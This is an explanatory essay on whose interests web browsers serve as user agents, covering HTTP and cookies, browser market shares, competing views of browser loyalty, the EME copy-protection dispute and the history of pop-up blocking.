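# The web browser as the user's agent: whose side it has taken, and what that suggests for personal AI agents

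## What a user agent is and how a browser stands between people and websites

A web browser is a program that fetches pages from websites and displays them on a person's phone or computer. The best known are Google's Chrome, Apple's Safari, Microsoft's Edge and Mozilla's Firefox. The browser is the most common kind of user agent, the term web standards use for any software that fetches, shows and acts on web content on behalf of the person using it.

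Because a browser is called an "agent", people naturally expect it to take the user's side, as a hired lawyer takes the client's. But browsers cost nothing to use, their makers earn money elsewhere (often from advertising and search), and a browser would be useless if websites refused to work with it. People have argued for over twenty years about whose side browsers really take. The argument now extends to personal AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks across many services for one person, because they are in a similar position between the user and those services.

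### From mail software to the web

The term "user agent" is older than the web. Datapro's *CCITT Recommendation X.400* records a "User Agent Layer" in X.400, an international standard for electronic mail with versions from 1984 and 1988. The idea behind the term was a division of labour. According to Crocker's *Internet Mail Architecture* (2009), the first standardised design for networked mail separated message user agents, the programs in which people wrote and read their mail, from message transfer agents, the machines that passed it along.

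In the later, more elaborate design that Crocker describes, one component does not fit neatly on either side of that line. The "originator" checks a message and submits it to the network. Crocker says it has a "dual allegiance" because it serves the message's author but also enforces the local mail operator's rules. Mail engineers had already encountered software that works for two parties at once, and had openly acknowledged it.

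The web borrowed the term for its own protocol, HTTP, the rules by which a browser asks for a page and a server (the computer that holds the website) sends it. W3C's *HTTP Request fields* (1992) lists "User-Agent" as one of the lines a browser could include in a request. The line named the software making the request, and was meant for gathering statistics and tracing programs that broke the protocol.

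HTTP/1.0, as quoted in SuikaWiki's *HTTP利用者エージェント*, then defined a user agent as the client that initiates a request, and its examples included web-crawling robots as well as browsers. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke), the current standard, keeps that definition and adds bathroom scales and light bulbs to the examples. The definition doesn't require a human to be present. When a colleague proposed in 2009 that the standard reserve "user agent" for cases with an actual user, Fielding replied that the term had never meant that somebody was watching the screen.

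So in the protocol itself, the term implies no loyalty. *User Agents* (Capadisli, 2026) gives it a much fuller meaning, defining a user agent by whom it works for and attaching duties of protection, honesty and loyalty. The definition covers browsers, the small browsers inside other apps, search engines, voice assistants and AI systems that act on websites for a person. The Technical Architecture Group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), one of the main bodies that write web standards, published the document as a note in October 2026. Notes of this kind bind nobody and carry no endorsement from W3C or its members. Much of the dispute over browsers concerns the difference between the protocol's meaning, which is about who sends the request, and the note's, which is about who benefits from it.

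### One page, step by step

Suppose a reader opens an article on a news site, news.example, which earns its money by leaving space for an advertising network, ads.example. The whole thing takes a second or two, and at every step the browser decides something that the site cannot. ("Decides" is shorthand. The browser's programmers settled the matter in advance, or left it to the reader as a setting.)

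When the reader types an address, the browser can check it against a list of dangerous sites before contacting the site, and show a warning in place of the page. If the reader types a few words instead, the browser sends those words to the search engine its maker chose, unless the reader has changed that setting.

The browser then sends a request that names the page wanted and usually includes the browser's name and version, the reader's preferred languages, and any cookie that news.example left on an earlier visit. The site also learns the device's IP address, the number that tells the network where to send the reply. Apart from that address, the browser controls most of what the request reveals. The 1992 list of request lines included one called "From", for the reader's own email address. Mainstream browsers leave it out, so websites don't automatically learn each visitor's email address.

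The server replies with a status code, the text and structure of the page, and often an instruction to store a cookie, a small piece of text such as "visitor=7f3a". Cookies exist because HTTP does not keep a record of earlier requests. Fielding and colleagues explain that a server can interpret each request in isolation, which keeps the system simple. But it also means that a site could not otherwise tell that the person opening page two is the person who signed in on page one. This cookie comes from the site in the address bar, so it is a first-party cookie. The browser controls whether to store it, for how long, and whether to send it back with later requests.

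The page is not complete yet. Its code tells the browser to fetch photographs and a style sheet from news.example, and a script from ads.example, an advertising network. The reader did not ask the browser to contact the advertising network, and HTTP does not require it to, since the instructions in a page's code are only requests. Mainstream browsers generally fetch everything listed, because pages often break otherwise.

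Most of the trouble starts with the request to ads.example. It can carry a "Referer" line, which tells the network what page the request came from. The W3C's early description gave innocent reasons for this line, such as letting a site find out who links to it and trace bad links. The request can also carry a cookie that ads.example set earlier. This is a third-party cookie, because the reader is visiting news.example, not ads.example. Suppose the same reader then visits a recipe site and a shoe shop that use the same network. If the browser attaches the same cookie each time, ads.example can see that visitor 7f3a reads the news, looks at recipes and shops for shoes. Linking one person's activity across unrelated websites is called tracking, and the three sites don't have to share any information about the reader with each other for it to happen.

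The browser could have left the cookie off. Capadisli discusses a similar case, in which a frame (a page within the page) appears on several unrelated sites. A browser that sends such frames a shared identifying cookie fails its user, Capadisli argues, because it can feasibly avoid doing so. An IP address can also help identify someone, but a browser cannot currently avoid revealing a stable one, so Capadisli does not count revealing it as a failure.

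Then the browser runs the page's scripts, which are programs, on the reader's own device. The script from ads.example might measure the screen, fetch an advertisement to fit, record whether the reader scrolls past it, and try to open a new window. It can use only the functions that the browser makes available. A browser can refuse the new window, ask the reader before sharing a location, and keep the script away from any file the reader hasn't picked. The script's access also depends on where the publisher puts it. A script placed directly in the article has the same powers as the article, including setting cookies in the name of news.example. If the advertisement sits in a frame from another site, the browser isolates it from the article.

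Finally, the browser draws the page, which may look different from what the site proposed. The browser can enlarge the type, translate the text, show only the article in a "reader mode", or put the words "not secure" beside the address. Standards leave a lot of this open. No specification requires bookmarks or reader modes, and browser makers write their own warnings and permission prompts, so the wording can differ considerably between browsers.

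### Extensions, engines and defaults

A user who dislikes some of the browser's choices can change some of them by adding an extension, a small program that alters what the browser does. The most familiar kind is the ad blocker, which can stop the request to ads.example before it leaves the device, or hide the space where the advertisement would have gone. But an extension can use only the functions that the browser's maker offers to extensions, and the maker can change those functions.

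A browser's engine is the part that turns a page's code into what appears on the screen. There are dozens of browsers but only three major engines, which Digital Matters' *Browser Engines in 2026* (2026) lists as Blink, Gecko and WebKit. Google develops Blink, which Chrome, Edge, Brave, Opera, Vivaldi and Samsung's browser all use. Mozilla develops Gecko for Firefox, and the Tor Browser uses it too. Safari uses Apple's WebKit. A small company that builds on Blink gets a modern browser for a fraction of the cost of writing one, but it also inherits Google's engineering decisions and has to do extra work for each one it wants to reverse.

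A default is the setting that applies unless the user changes it. Examples include the browser that comes with a phone, the search engine in that browser's address bar, and how the browser treats third-party cookies. Many people never open the settings, so in practice whoever sets the defaults decides for them.

### Who makes browsers, and who pays

The table shows each browser's share of web traffic in the third quarter of 2026. The figures come from TechnologyChecker's *Chrome Market Share Q3 2026* (2026), which uses data from Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large part of the web. They exclude traffic that Cloudflare classes as automated, and the September figures are provisional.

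| Browser | Maker | Engine | Share, July–September 2026 | Where the maker's money mainly comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Google | Blink (mostly WebKit on iPhones) | 68.60% | Advertising, above all beside search results |
| Safari | Apple | WebKit | 17.77% | Devices and services, including payments from Google for default search |
| Edge | Microsoft | Blink | 6.93% | Business software and cloud computing, with some search advertising |
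| Firefox | Mozilla | Gecko | 3.65% | Payments from search engines, chiefly Google |
| Samsung's browser | Samsung | Blink | 1.63% | Phones, chips and other electronics |
| Opera | Opera | Blink | 1.23% | Search payments and advertising |

Google appears in the last column of more rows than its own. It sells the advertising, and it also pays Apple and Mozilla to be the default search engine in Safari and Firefox. Apple has received billions of dollars a year from this arrangement and would still be very rich without it, but Mozilla depends on its payments much more.

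Browsers other than Chrome also use Google's engine, Blink. Together, the Blink browsers in the table account for about 78% of traffic. That figure includes Chrome on iPhones, which runs on WebKit because Apple long required every iPhone browser to use it and, outside the European Union, in effect still does. Without Chrome on iPhones, Blink's share is a little under three quarters.

These shares are less precise than their two decimal places imply. They count requests rather than people, and they rely largely on browsers identifying themselves truthfully. Cloudflare's *Browser Market Share Report for 2025 Q4* explains that the company works mainly from the User-Agent line, which was already used for statistics in 1992. Other counts also put Chrome first, but with different shares. StatCounter, which measures visits to sites that carry its code, had Chrome at 65.6% in September 2026, while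 on Wikipedia and its sister sites Chrome had 53.9% in July. Firefox does better on computers than on phones. *Latest desktop browser stats suggest Firefox is losing steam* (Cubbins, 2026) reports that it had 5.64% of desktop use in November 2026, up from 4.26% a year earlier.

Default browsers lead on phones but not on computers. On Android phones, where Chrome usually comes already installed, it has about 93% of traffic. Safari is the default on iPhones and has 74%. But Safari is also the default on Macs, and there Chrome leads it by 58% to 36%. On Windows, Chrome leads Microsoft's Edge, the default, by more than three to one. TechnologyChecker concludes that Safari leads on the iPhone because Apple controls the platform, not because users prefer it. That is probably too strong, since people may care less about which browser they have on a phone. The Mac and Windows figures show that being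 the default doesn't guarantee a browser the lead, at least where a rival is easy to install and has something people want.

### How to tell whether loyalty is compromised

A browser's loyalty is compromised when its user's interests conflict with someone else's and it serves its maker or another party, even though it could have served the user. This test depends on what the software did. A company that earns its money from advertising has a reason to build a browser that suits advertisers, but plenty of criticism of browsers wrongly treats such a motive as proof that the company acted on it.

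The third-party cookie shows how the test works. The reader would rather not have the company behind ads.example compile a list of the sites they visit, but the company wants that list. The best evidence that the browser could have withheld the cookie is a rival browser that already does so without making the web unusable. If one exists and this browser still sends the cookie by default, it fails the test. A setting buried in a menu helps the few who find it, but most people get the default. The browser does not fail the test by sending the reader's IP address, because it had no alternative.

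A browser's loyalty is harder to judge when its user's interests conflict. Withholding third-party cookies, for example, can break features the user wants, such as signing in to one site with an account from another. A browser maker may also strike a poor bargain with websites in good faith. Capadisli would not count that as disloyal so long as the maker put users first, and does not count taking payment as disloyal in itself. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a maker put users first, but they can see what the browser sent, blocked or displayed, and what other browsers did at the same time.

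The test has its own weakness, because a browser can pass it by protecting users when doing so costs its maker nothing. Apple sells devices, so it can block an advertising network's cookies without losing much. The same decision at Google would affect the company's main source of income. Cases in which siding with the user would have cost the maker money are more telling.

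## Four views of whom a browser should serve

Judging browsers by their loyalty to users assumes that they owe users loyalty, and people disagree about that. Some think a browser owes its user complete loyalty. Others think it should balance the interests of users and websites fairly, or that it is an ordinary product and only needs decent competitors. Still others think the debate should start with who owns the underlying technology, because the owner has already limited what any browser can do for its user.

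### The user-first view

People who hold the user-first view think a browser owes its user undivided loyalty whenever interests conflict. Robin Berjon, a web technologist who worked at *The New York Times* until 2022, argued for this in his paper "The Fiduciary Duties of User Agents". A fiduciary is someone who must put another person's interests ahead of their own. The writer and campaigner Cory Doctorow discusses Berjon's paper in *The disenshittified internet starts with loyal "user agents"* (Pluralistic, 2024). He gives the example of a lawyer who thinks a client should settle and must say so, even though a long case would bring in more fees.

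A fiduciary browser may disobey an instruction in order to do what its user wants. In Doctorow's account, Berjon argues that people often can't say exactly what they want from a browser. They want a secure connection, for instance, without knowing anything about cryptography, so a browser serves them when it refuses to open a page because the connection looks unsafe. By the same reasoning, a fiduciary browser would block tracking without being asked. Berjon considers writing the duty into law, partly because regulators have enforced the GDPR, Europe's main privacy law, poorly.

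In W3C's *Privacy Principles* (2025), Berjon and Jeffrey Yasskin of Google argue that asking users what they want puts the work on the wrong person. A website's software collects data about every visitor automatically, while each visitor has to read notices and change settings by hand, and it would take a lot of patience to make a considered choice about every tracker on every page. Berjon and Yasskin call this imbalance an "automation asymmetry", and they think the browser should correct it by acting automatically on the user's behalf.

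W3C holds that a browser owes its user a duty of loyalty "in all situations", including against its own maker. A browser is disloyal if it handles data in a way that hurts the user and benefits someone else, even if it also does something useful for the user. When the browser itself benefits, this is called "self-dealing".

Internet engineers had already adopted a similar principle for their own work. Mark Nottingham wrote *The Internet is for End Users* (RFC 8890, 2020) for the Internet Architecture Board, a committee of senior engineers. It argues that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes standards such as HTTP, should favour end users when their interests conflict with those of other parties. The document is advice, not a standard. It uses the browser as its example of a design that works for users. Without one, people would have to download a program from each service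 and trust it with everything on their computers. A browser gives each site only limited access.

RFC 8890 is less one-sided than people who quote it sometimes suggest. It gives standards writers guidance on whom to favour, but gives browser makers no direct guidance. Nottingham counts publishers and sellers among the end users, as well as people who appear in someone else's photograph. He admits that engineers have no special insight into what is good for users, and leaves each working group to decide what counts as harming them.

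The W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG) applied the principle to browsers themselves in its October note, *User Agents*. Capadisli, one of the note's two editors, spells out what its three duties require:

- **Protection.** Visiting a page should be safe, and the browser should reveal no more about the user than it needs to.
- **Honesty.** The browser should explain what is happening in words the user can understand. A browser that persuades people to sign in, then quietly uses their account details to target advertisements, breaks this duty.
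- **Loyalty.** The browser should put the user's interests ahead of its maker's and everyone else's. It should also let people leave for another browser and take their bookmarks, history and passwords with them.

The other editor works at Google, which is some evidence that outsiders aren't the only ones who want these duties. But the note doesn't commit Google to anything, because neither W3C nor its members endorse such notes. W3C and its members did endorse the *Privacy Principles*, which are stricter.

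The editors also softened W3C's *Web User Agents* (2026) on payment while drafting it. In August, it allowed a loyal browser to collect payment if the payment was "fair" and agreed in advance. By October both conditions were gone, and Capadisli now accepts payment even where the user only passively accepted the arrangement, as with a pre-installed default. The August wording gave critics conditions they could check, and payments for default search would have had trouble meeting them, because few users ever agree to those payments.

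Some advocates want users to have more power over the browser, not just better treatment from it. In *The Case for User Agent Extremism* (2013), the technologist and blogger Anil Dash argued that there should be no limit on how a browser may change a page for its user, whether by removing the advertisements or printing everything upside down. He wanted every browser to come "unlocked", like a phone that works on any network. He also insisted that add-ons be easy to install, because they change very little if most people can't use them. Dash doubted that Apple would ever allow ad blockers in Safari on the iPhone, but Apple did so in 2015, so his pessimism about browser makers' motives was not always a reliable guide to their actions.

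Doctorow separates "clumsy" agents, which fail their users by accident, from "faithless" ones, which fail them by design. He wants users to be able to overrule the browser even when it is protecting them. Security engineers object that a fraudster can talk a victim into using any override that exists. Doctorow accepts this but points to bank transfers. Fraudsters go through a bank's checks several times a day and learn how to pass them, while an honest customer with an emergency meets them for the first time and gets stuck. The example shows that extra checks can eventually do more harm than good, but not where that point lies for browser warnings.

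He also argues that the power to override software benefits users even if they seldom use it, because it changes companies' incentives. If a website makes its advertisements more intrusive, its readers can install ad blockers, so the site has a reason to hold back. A phone app's maker has much less reason to, because anyone who reverse-engineers the app to build a blocker risks prosecution under American copyright law.

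Berjon himself complains that today's browsers do too little. In *You're Gonna Need A Bigger Browser*, he observes that nearly all of a browser engine's sophistication goes into carrying out websites' instructions. He wants browsers to take over jobs such as filtering social media and managing subscriptions, which people now leave to the companies they deal with.

### The bargain view

Nottingham, who wrote RFC 8890, has also given the clearest statement of the bargain view, that browsers negotiate terms between all users and all websites. In *What's Missing in the ‘Agentic’ Story* (April 2026), he agrees that a browser represents its user but adds that "it's an agent for them too", meaning the sites. Site owners want their pages to look as designed, while some users need to change them in order to read them. Users don't want sites to track them, but site owners need some idea of how people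 use their pages. Browser makers and others work out the compromises in public, at bodies such as W3C and the IETF.

The case for this arrangement is that a browser has more bargaining power than any one user. A person who had to negotiate with each website separately would lose, because the site can do without any one visitor and the visitor would soon tire of arguing. Nottingham offers cookie banners as proof, since they leave each person to negotiate on every site, and most people click whatever makes the banner go away. A browser negotiates once for everybody. Nottingham compares the result to a global treaty that gives every user the same deal, including people who know nothing about cookies.

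Publishers gain from the treaty as well, since they can predict roughly what a browser will do with their pages. If browsers acted only on their users' wishes, publishers would have less reason to make their pages openly available. A user-first advocate can answer that a browser working only for its users would still have reason to compromise, because users would lose out if publishers left. The two views would then often recommend the same thing, but they differ when a compromise serves publishers and the browser maker well and users only slightly.

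The treaty comparison involves some tension, because Nottingham values both giving every user the same deal and letting people choose the browser that represents them best, which they can do only if the deals differ. Common standards set a minimum, and browser makers compete to offer more. A more serious difficulty is that users don't elect the negotiators. Trade union members can vote out leaders who settle for too little, but browser users can only switch to another browser, whose maker may have helped negotiate the same standards. Capadisli recognises the problem and expects organisations that make browsers to seek out users' varied interests when they help write standards, without claiming to be users' only representatives.

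Nottingham admits that people disagree about where the balance should lie, and gives copy protection and tracking as examples.

### Copy protection for video

Film companies use digital rights management (DRM) to let people watch a film without keeping a copy. DRM software scrambles the film and unscrambles it only on the company's conditions. On the web, this used to require a plug-in, an extra program that viewers had to install. In February 2012, several W3C members proposed Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), a standard way for web pages to play scrambled video without a plug-in (W3C, 2016).

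With EME, a script in the page finds out which decryption module the browser can use. The module generates a key request, and the script passes it to the video company's server. The server returns a licence containing the key, and the module decrypts the film and enforces the company's conditions. W3C standardised the functions that the script uses, but not the decryption module, which is proprietary.

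A browser with EME therefore contains a component that blocks some of the user's instructions for a film company's benefit. For example, the user can't save a film on cheap wifi to watch later unless the company permits it. On a simple reading of the duty of loyalty, a browser shouldn't include such a component.

Capadisli nonetheless defends EME as an imperfect bargain that a loyal browser could strike. By about 2012, browser makers feared that film companies would offer their films only in apps and on devices outside the web. The companies had no reason to believe a viewer who promised not to copy anything. EME made that promise credible by having the browser enforce it. Capadisli thinks such a commitment is loyal if it restricts only the service in question, leaves the user's other data and settings alone, and lets the user walk away. If the browser makers had put users first, even a bad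 deal would count as a mistake, not disloyalty. Yasskin (2025), writing for the TAG, had already described EME as a bargain in which browsers negotiated for their users.

Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web and was then W3C's director, made the practical case for EME in W3C's *On EME in HTML5* in February 2017. He noted that a phone app showing a protected film can record exactly when and where a person watches each part of it, while a browser with EME can put the decryption module in a sandbox, which limits what the module can reach and report. Berners-Lee accepted that DRM prevents people from making backup copies and puts security researchers at legal risk. But W3C had no power to ban DRM, and he thought viewers were safer with it inside a browser than outside one. Watson, of Netflix, argued that EME also moved the choice of DRM system from video companies to browser makers, who have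 stronger reasons to care about users' security.

Berners-Lee acknowledged that the safety argument has a gap. The standard does not require a sandbox, although Firefox and Chrome both used one. When a commenter on his post pointed to an earlier request on the subject, the working group's chair replied that the work fell outside the group's charter.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group that Doctorow represented at W3C, objected mainly to EME's effect on people who weren't party to the deal. Before EME, a newcomer could build a browser that displayed everything W3C's standards covered by following those standards. EFF's *Interoperability and the W3C* (2016) explains that under EME, anyone building a new browser would also need a business agreement with one of a handful of companies that supply decryption modules. A volunteer project might never get such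 an agreement, and it couldn't safely write its own module because laws such as section 1201 of America's Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbid bypassing DRM, sometimes even for lawful purposes.

DRM could also leave disabled viewers worse off, because it blocks accessibility tools that have to alter or inspect the picture unless the video company provides them. EFF's examples included a tool that shifts colours for colour-blind viewers and another that could find flashing images before they trigger a seizure. When W3C announced the finished standard, it said that EME would work with the web's accessibility features, but this is true only of features the surrounding page supplies.

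EFF offered to stop opposing EME if W3C's members promised not to use DRM law against people who were doing nothing else unlawful. Companies could still have sued anyone who infringed their copyright. According to EFF, the largest corporate members and W3C's leadership refused. Slashdot's *HTML5 DRM Standard Is a Go* reports that the members approved EME in September 2017 by 58.4% to 30.8%, with the rest abstaining. EFF then resigned from W3C.

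The refusal is the best evidence against the claim that the negotiators put users first. The compromise would have left the film companies' copyrights intact and given users more competition and safer software. Google, Apple and Microsoft also ran their own video services, so they had interests on both sides of the bargain. Berners-Lee gave a more innocent reason why an earlier attempt to protect security researchers failed. He said the companies in the working group weren't necessarily the ones likely to sue, so W3C had little leverage.

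Comparing rival browsers is often the best way to judge whom a browser serves, but it doesn't help much here because the main ones all adopted EME. Nobody can be sure that the films would have left the web without it. EME was probably good for someone who wants to watch a film tonight. It was worse for people who wanted to build or repair browsers, and for the users they might have served.

### The market view

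People who hold the market view regard a browser as a product. They think it needs no special duty of loyalty, any more than a car does, as long as dissatisfied users can switch, so new browsers matter a great deal to them. The W3C TAG included this argument in an early draft of its note, pointing out that many browsers are free and that researchers look for bad behaviour and publicise it, which helps users decide which browsers to trust. Nottingham made the related point in RFC 8890 that standards allow several browsers to open the same pages, which makes switching fairly easy and gives browser makers a reason to consider what users need.

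Publishers and advertisers also argue that a browser that blocks advertisements or tracking takes income from the sites its user reads. Most people read most websites for free because advertising pays for them, and advertisers pay more when they can choose their audience and measure the results. One person who blocks them gets the articles for free at others' expense, but if everyone did, there might be fewer articles, or more of them behind paywalls. On the market view, nobody has to decide centrally how much tracking is a fair exchange for free reading. Readers who dislike the terms can use a stricter browser, and publishers who lose too much income can charge for access.

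This is a problem for the user-first view, since giving each user what they want from a browser can leave users as a whole worse off. But it justifies advertising more clearly than tracking. A newspaper can sell ad space without knowing which other sites its readers visit, though perhaps for less. W3C also warns that companies often justify disloyal uses of data by saying that these uses fund something good, and thinks such arrangements need collective oversight.

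Chrome leads on Windows even though it isn't the default there, which gives the market view some support. But this doesn't show that people choose a browser because it serves their interests. Users notice immediately when a browser is slow, but they can't see whether it helps companies track them. Berjon thinks most people don't see the browser as separate from the search engine. If so, they are hardly comparing rival agents. Building a new browser is also very hard, as Nottingham acknowledged when he described switching browsers as easy.

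In the early draft, the W3C TAG qualified its own argument by warning that the browser market could also create conflicts of interest, and that browser makers that stopped caring about users would have to lose customers quickly, before the attitude spread. The published note contains neither the argument nor the warning.

### The structural view

On the structural view, whoever owns and funds the technical infrastructure decides what any user agent can do. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) make the fullest case for this view in *Agentic AI*. They focus less on whether a given browser is loyal than on which kinds of agent can exist. For example, if no browser can play a film without a licensed module, even a loyal browser will need that module to play it.

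They look for control in three places, which they call dimensions:

- **Infrastructure** is what an agent runs on, such as a browser engine or the functions available to extensions.
- **Knowledge** is how an agent learns what it needs to know. An ad blocker may use a filter list, a shared list of rules that tells it which requests to stop and which parts of a page to hide. Anyone can read such a list and argue about it, which isn't true of a company's private classifier.
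- **Objectives** are what someone has set the agent to achieve, including its default settings.

People could argue openly about each of these. Gamba and colleagues think companies and industry bodies tend to settle them instead through technical specifications, which then look like engineering facts. They call this "depoliticization". One of their examples is Manifest V3, Chrome's current rules for extensions, with which Google changed what all ad blockers could do without banning any of them.

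Email spam shows why this might matter even when the product gets better. In the 1990s and early 2000s, volunteers kept public lists of computers that sent spam. The lists made mistakes, sometimes blocking whole regions, but people on them could find out why and object. Then criminals began sending spam from huge networks of hijacked computers, and large email companies responded with filters trained on their customers' mail. Inboxes improved a lot, but senders could no longer find out why a filter had rejected their messages. The main industry group that discusses the rules also meets in private. Gamba and colleagues conclude that users' experience and their collective power to challenge decisions can move in opposite directions.

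Gamba and colleagues compare spam filters, ad blockers, the recommender systems that choose what people see on sites such as YouTube, and robo-advisors, which invest people's savings automatically. They chose these four because all were presented as acting for users, had been around long enough to be well studied, and had turned out differently. Volunteers have run ad-blocking lists for years, whereas platforms controlled recommender systems from the start. With spam, an open arrangement collapsed. Robo-advisors developed under existing financial regulation, but the companies kept a lot of discretion over the details. Audits found that some questions on their risk questionnaires had no visible effect on the result.

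They draw three conditions from these histories under which users can keep challenging how agents work. People outside the company must be able to observe what they need to know, have infrastructure the company doesn't control, and have a formal way to contest decisions.

A comparison like this can show that a pattern has occurred and suggest why. It can't show how common the pattern is, because the researchers chose four cases whose outcomes they already knew. They also derived their three dimensions from those cases, so it's unsurprising that the dimensions fit them well. The technologies differ in many other ways, and there are simpler explanations. For example, private filters may have won because they were better at stopping spam. Gamba and colleagues argue that no rival explanation accounts for all four histories, but each history may have a different explanation. They concede that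 they can't tell whether better spam filtering required the loss of public control.

To their credit, they say what would count against their view, such as a case in which users easily recovered control after losing it on several dimensions at once, although "easily" is open to argument. Their most convincing evidence is a narrower comparison. The ad blocker uBlock Origin kept its full abilities on Firefox, which retained the older functions for extensions, while Chrome could no longer run the same filter lists in full. The lists and the volunteers were the same, so the difference came from the browser. This shows that the owner of the infrastructure had the power to limit the agent. It doesn't show why Google used that power, and Firefox's survival also supports the market view.

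### Where the views disagree about facts

Part of this disagreement is about what people owe each other, and no browser's history will settle it. But the views also lead people to expect different answers to some factual questions:

- Is rivalry between browsers enough to make their makers side with users?
- Will websites honour a browser's request not to track its user if no law makes them?
- Can a company that earns its money from advertising protect people from tracking?
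- Who has the final say over what an extension can do, the user or the browser's maker?
- Do payments for the default search engine change how browser makers treat their users?
- Can a website refuse to deal with the software a user has chosen?

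## Does competition make browsers side with users? The case of pop-up blocking

Pop-up advertisements are a good early test of whether competition makes browsers side with users. Most people disliked them, and several small browsers could block them by 2002. But Internet Explorer, the Microsoft browser that at least nine in ten people then used, didn't block them until 2004.

A pop-up is an advertisement that opens in a new browser window on top of the page someone is reading. A pop-under opens behind the page, so the reader may find it only later, with no idea which site it came from. Both rely on "window.open", a function that browsers offer to every website. When a script in the page calls it, the browser opens a window with the address and size the script specifies.

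Advertisers bought pop-ups because they worked. The trade publication MediaPost reported in 2003 that a thousand pop-ups cost between $15 and $35, compared with $3 to $7 for a thousand standard banners. It also cited data on 168 million ads from Advertising.com, an advertising network, in which people clicked on pop-ups 13 times as often as on standard banners and went on to do what the advertiser wanted, such as buying something, 14 times as often.

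But pop-ups made up only a small part of online advertising. ClickZ's *Study: Pop-Ups Not So Prevalent* cites figures from the research firm Nielsen//NetRatings showing that advertisers bought 11.3 billion pop-up and pop-under impressions (an impression is one showing of an ad) in the first seven months of 2002, about 2% of the online total. Of the 2,165 companies that used the format, 63 bought 80% of those impressions. The 2% is a share of ads shown, so the share of online advertising spending was probably higher.

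### How a browser tells a wanted window from an unwanted one

The simplest blocker blocks every new window, including ones people want. In 2003, Google's toolbar, an add-on for Internet Explorer, blocked banks' sign-in forms along with advertisements, according to ClickZ's *Google Officially Releases Toolbar Update*.

Microsoft's engineers started from the same rule but made an exception. In Microsoft's *XP SP2 RC1*, a developer on the Internet Explorer team explains that brokers used small windows to define trading terms, and clothing shops used them for size charts. People opened these windows by clicking, whereas advertisements usually opened by themselves. So when a script called "window.open", the browser checked whether the user had just clicked. If so, it opened only one window, which stopped cascades of pop-ups. Otherwise it opened nothing, returned a failure to the script, and showed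 the user a notice with the option to allow pop-ups from that site once or always.

A click is only a rough sign of what someone wants, and pop-ups could get around the test. A site could trick a visitor into clicking. Spyware on the computer could open windows without the browser's permission, and so could some ActiveX controls, small programs that websites could run inside Internet Explorer. Microsoft's *on pop-ups* says the team couldn't block those controls without breaking legitimate sites. Users could choose a stricter setting that also blocked windows opened by a click, and hold down a key when they wanted to allow one.

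Microsoft did not publish the exact rules. In Microsoft's *The Internet Explorer pop-up blocker follows guidelines, not rules* (2007), the Windows developer Raymond Chen refused to give them to a customer who wanted to make sure his company's pop-ups got through. Chen argued that advertisers would find a loophole in any published rule and then object when Microsoft closed it. He instead offered the principle that a window must open in direct response to the user's action, so a site can't save a click and use it to open a window later.

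This complicates the structural view that outsiders should be able to read and challenge the rules, because the outsiders most eager to read these rules wanted to get past the blocker. But secrecy may not have been essential, since Chen acknowledged that some people said Firefox had disclosed its own rules.

### From Opera to Netscape

Small browsers offered pop-up blocking first. *No-popup Browser* (Phrozen Crew, 2001), an April post to a web developers' mailing list, named Opera and Mosaic as browsers that could refuse to open new windows. Mozilla 1.0, a free browser that volunteers and Netscape staff built together, followed in June 2002 with a setting, "Open unrequested windows", that users could turn off.

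Netscape used the same code for its own browser and could have included the setting with almost no extra work, but left it out of Netscape 7.0, released that August. Netscape belonged to AOL, America's largest internet provider, and Neowin's *Netscape 7 will have NO ad-blocking features* pointed out that both companies' sites used pop-ups. Netscape put a similar-looking option in the same place in the menu, but it didn't block pop-ups. Rapoza (2002), in *Netscape 7.0 Shrivels Under Mozillas Shadow*, could think of no reason for this except to mislead users into believing that it blocked them. That is a reviewer's guess about the motive, but Netscape clearly removed a working feature that its users would have liked.

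AOL held out against pop-up blocking for less than four months. EarthLink, a rival internet provider, began giving its customers a blocker in August. In October, AOL announced that it would stop accepting pop-up ads from other companies, although the law firm Pinsent Masons reported that AOL had expected to make $30 million in profit from pop-ups in 2003. Netscape 7.01 included a pop-up blocker in December.

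AOL's ban on pop-ups didn't cover advertisements from its parent company, AOL Time Warner, and EarthLink took out full-page newspaper advertisements listing the hundreds of AOL Time Warner businesses that could still use pop-ups, as InternetNews' *EarthLink: Read AOL's Fine Print* (2002) describes. AOL gave its subscribers a pop-up blocker in March 2003 but continued to serve pop-ups for its parent's businesses.

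It is less clear whether the Netscape browser also exempted AOL's sites. A bug report, Mozilla's *[popup blocking] upgrading from ns7.02 with a blacklist*, mentions that Netscape 7.02 came with a default list of sites that could still open pop-ups, but doesn't name them. Because AOL exempted its own advertisements, it is reasonable to suspect that its sites were on the list.

### Why Microsoft's test version left blocking off

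People who wanted to keep Internet Explorer could add a blocker to it. Google, which had offered a toolbar since 2000, released a version with a blocker in August 2003, and Yahoo added a blocker to its own toolbar a few months later. InternetNews' *Yahoo! Joins Cadre Speeding Demise of Pop-Ups* says that Yahoo's blocker was on by default.

In November 2003, Microsoft said it would build pop-up blocking into Internet Explorer as part of Service Pack 2, a free security update for Windows XP. The first test version came out in December with blocking off by default. According to InternetNews' *IE Pop-up Blocker Defaults to “Off”*, a Microsoft spokesperson said the company planned to leave it off but would decide based on users' feedback. The spokesperson gave no reason for the initial choice.

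Microsoft had some commercial reasons to hesitate. MSN, its internet service and group of websites, had sold pop-ups, and blocking them was a major selling point of two paid MSN subscriptions, according to Directions on Microsoft's *MSN Toolbar in Beta* (2004). But both reasons were disappearing. MSN stopped selling pop-ups in America at the end of 2003, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Takes Aim at Pesky Pop-Up Web Ads*, and early in 2004 it began giving away a toolbar with almost the same blocker.

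Microsoft may also have had more innocent reasons for leaving blocking off by default. Netscape and Apple's Safari did the same, so Microsoft was following normal practice. Its engineers also worried about breaking websites. In Microsoft's *windows xp sp2 rc2*, the same developer describes a lot of work to balance effective blocking against damage to existing sites. This caution seems at least as likely an explanation as protecting revenue.

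The next test version, in March 2004, had blocking on by default. InternetNews' *Windows XP SP2 Turns ‘On’ Pop-up Blocking* quotes Microsoft as saying that it made the change after "significant customer feedback". Blocking stayed on in the final version, which Microsoft released that August. However, Kaminski (2004) noted in *IE for WinXP SP2 Explained* that people with older versions of Windows couldn't get the update.

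### What advertisers predicted, and what happened

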